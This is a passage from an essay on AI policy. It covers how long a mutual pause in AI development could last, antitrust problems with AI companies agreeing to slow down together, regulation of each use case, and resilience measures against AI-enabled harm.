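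Even a pause that both sides want may not last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Most of the follower's early progress comes from the leader's discoveries, and it gains less from them as it gets closer, so it would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. In that time, the leader could notice cheating and restart. But chips keep improving and accumulating during the pause. By month 24, a follower that cheated could catch up in 5.7 months, which leaves the leader less time to respond, and the inspections needed to deter cheating cost more than the agreement is worth.

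In Gan's main example that happens after 18.9 months. The agreement can last 25.5 months if both countries also carry out verified safety research, and 31.8 if inspections cost half as much. If inspections cost twice as much, it can't start at all. Gan describes the inputs as an illustrative scenario, and one of them, a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, comes from the AI Futures Project. The exact months therefore mean little, but the mechanism is plausible and is a problem for that group's proposed five-year pause. It suggests that a long pause would have to restrict the supply of chips as well as their use.

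Gan also finds that, in his model, a risk budget with a monthly ceiling makes the leading country safer but the world more dangerous if the follower keeps racing. The ceiling slows the leader most near the end, when its systems are most powerful, so the follower can catch up at a dangerous stage.

### May competitors agree to slow down?

An agreement among a few American companies would be quicker than a treaty, but it may violate antitrust law. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei asked for a waiver so that rival laboratories could discuss joint limits on the pace of development (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). According to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, he wanted companies to slow development rather than halt it, taking enough time to align and safeguard their models, and he wanted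 outside evaluators to confirm that they had done so. Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver.

Both remarks soon appeared in a lawsuit. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built the complaint from the companies' public statements. They argue that paying subscribers lose if rivals agree to improve their products more slowly (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The consumers still have to prove that there was an agreement, because public support for the same idea does not amount to one.

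If AI companies agree to slow down together, a safety defence may fail under competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers said that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Court replied that it was for Congress to decide whether competition was bad for the public. The rule has a good purpose, because any cartel could claim to be protecting somebody. But it fits AI badly, because a slowdown would mostly protect bystanders and competition law is mainly concerned with customers.

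In *AI & Antitrust*, a November survey by the US Chamber of Commerce, most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Constantin (2026) writes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that no authority in Europe could grant the companies a waiver. The Bloomberg editorial in The Korea Times prefers the White House accord, under which the companies meet regularly to set safety standards with government oversight.

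A law that applied to every company would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, and Amodei, signed a petition asking the American government to help pace the development of automated AI research. The antitrust dispute strengthens their case for acting through government.

### Rules for each use, and preparation for failure

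AEI, a critic of general precaution, argues that rules written for older predictive software suit today's general-purpose models poorly, and that governments should regulate particular applications case by case. Hospital regulators understand the harm a wrong diagnosis can do, and banking regulators understand unfair lending, so each can demand proof suited to its field without deciding whether AI as a whole is safe.

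This suits most present harms, but it brings back Thoma's problem because nobody is responsible for the total. It also misses harms that occur before anyone has chosen a use, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

The other alternative is resilience. The Bloomberg editorial recommends that governments harden power grids and other critical infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks, speed up security repairs and get defensive tools to as many legitimate users as possible. It also recommends confidential reporting of dangerous capabilities and clearer liability for harm.

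Resilience avoids several of the difficulties above. A hospital can install backup systems without proof that a model is dangerous, and the backups work equally well in a storm. A country can strengthen its defences without losing its lead, so it has no reason to wait for its rivals. The protection also applies to every release, including those by companies that ignore the rules. If better defences stopped half of all potential catastrophes, the chance of at least one after 35 releases, each with a 2 per cent risk, would fall from 51 per cent to about 30 per cent.

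Thirty per cent is still far above what Aaronson would accept, and defences would not reduce every danger equally. Vaccine factories and backup power would help against an engineered virus or a cyberattack, but much less against a superintelligence that could plan around them, which is the danger for which people most want to stop the release.
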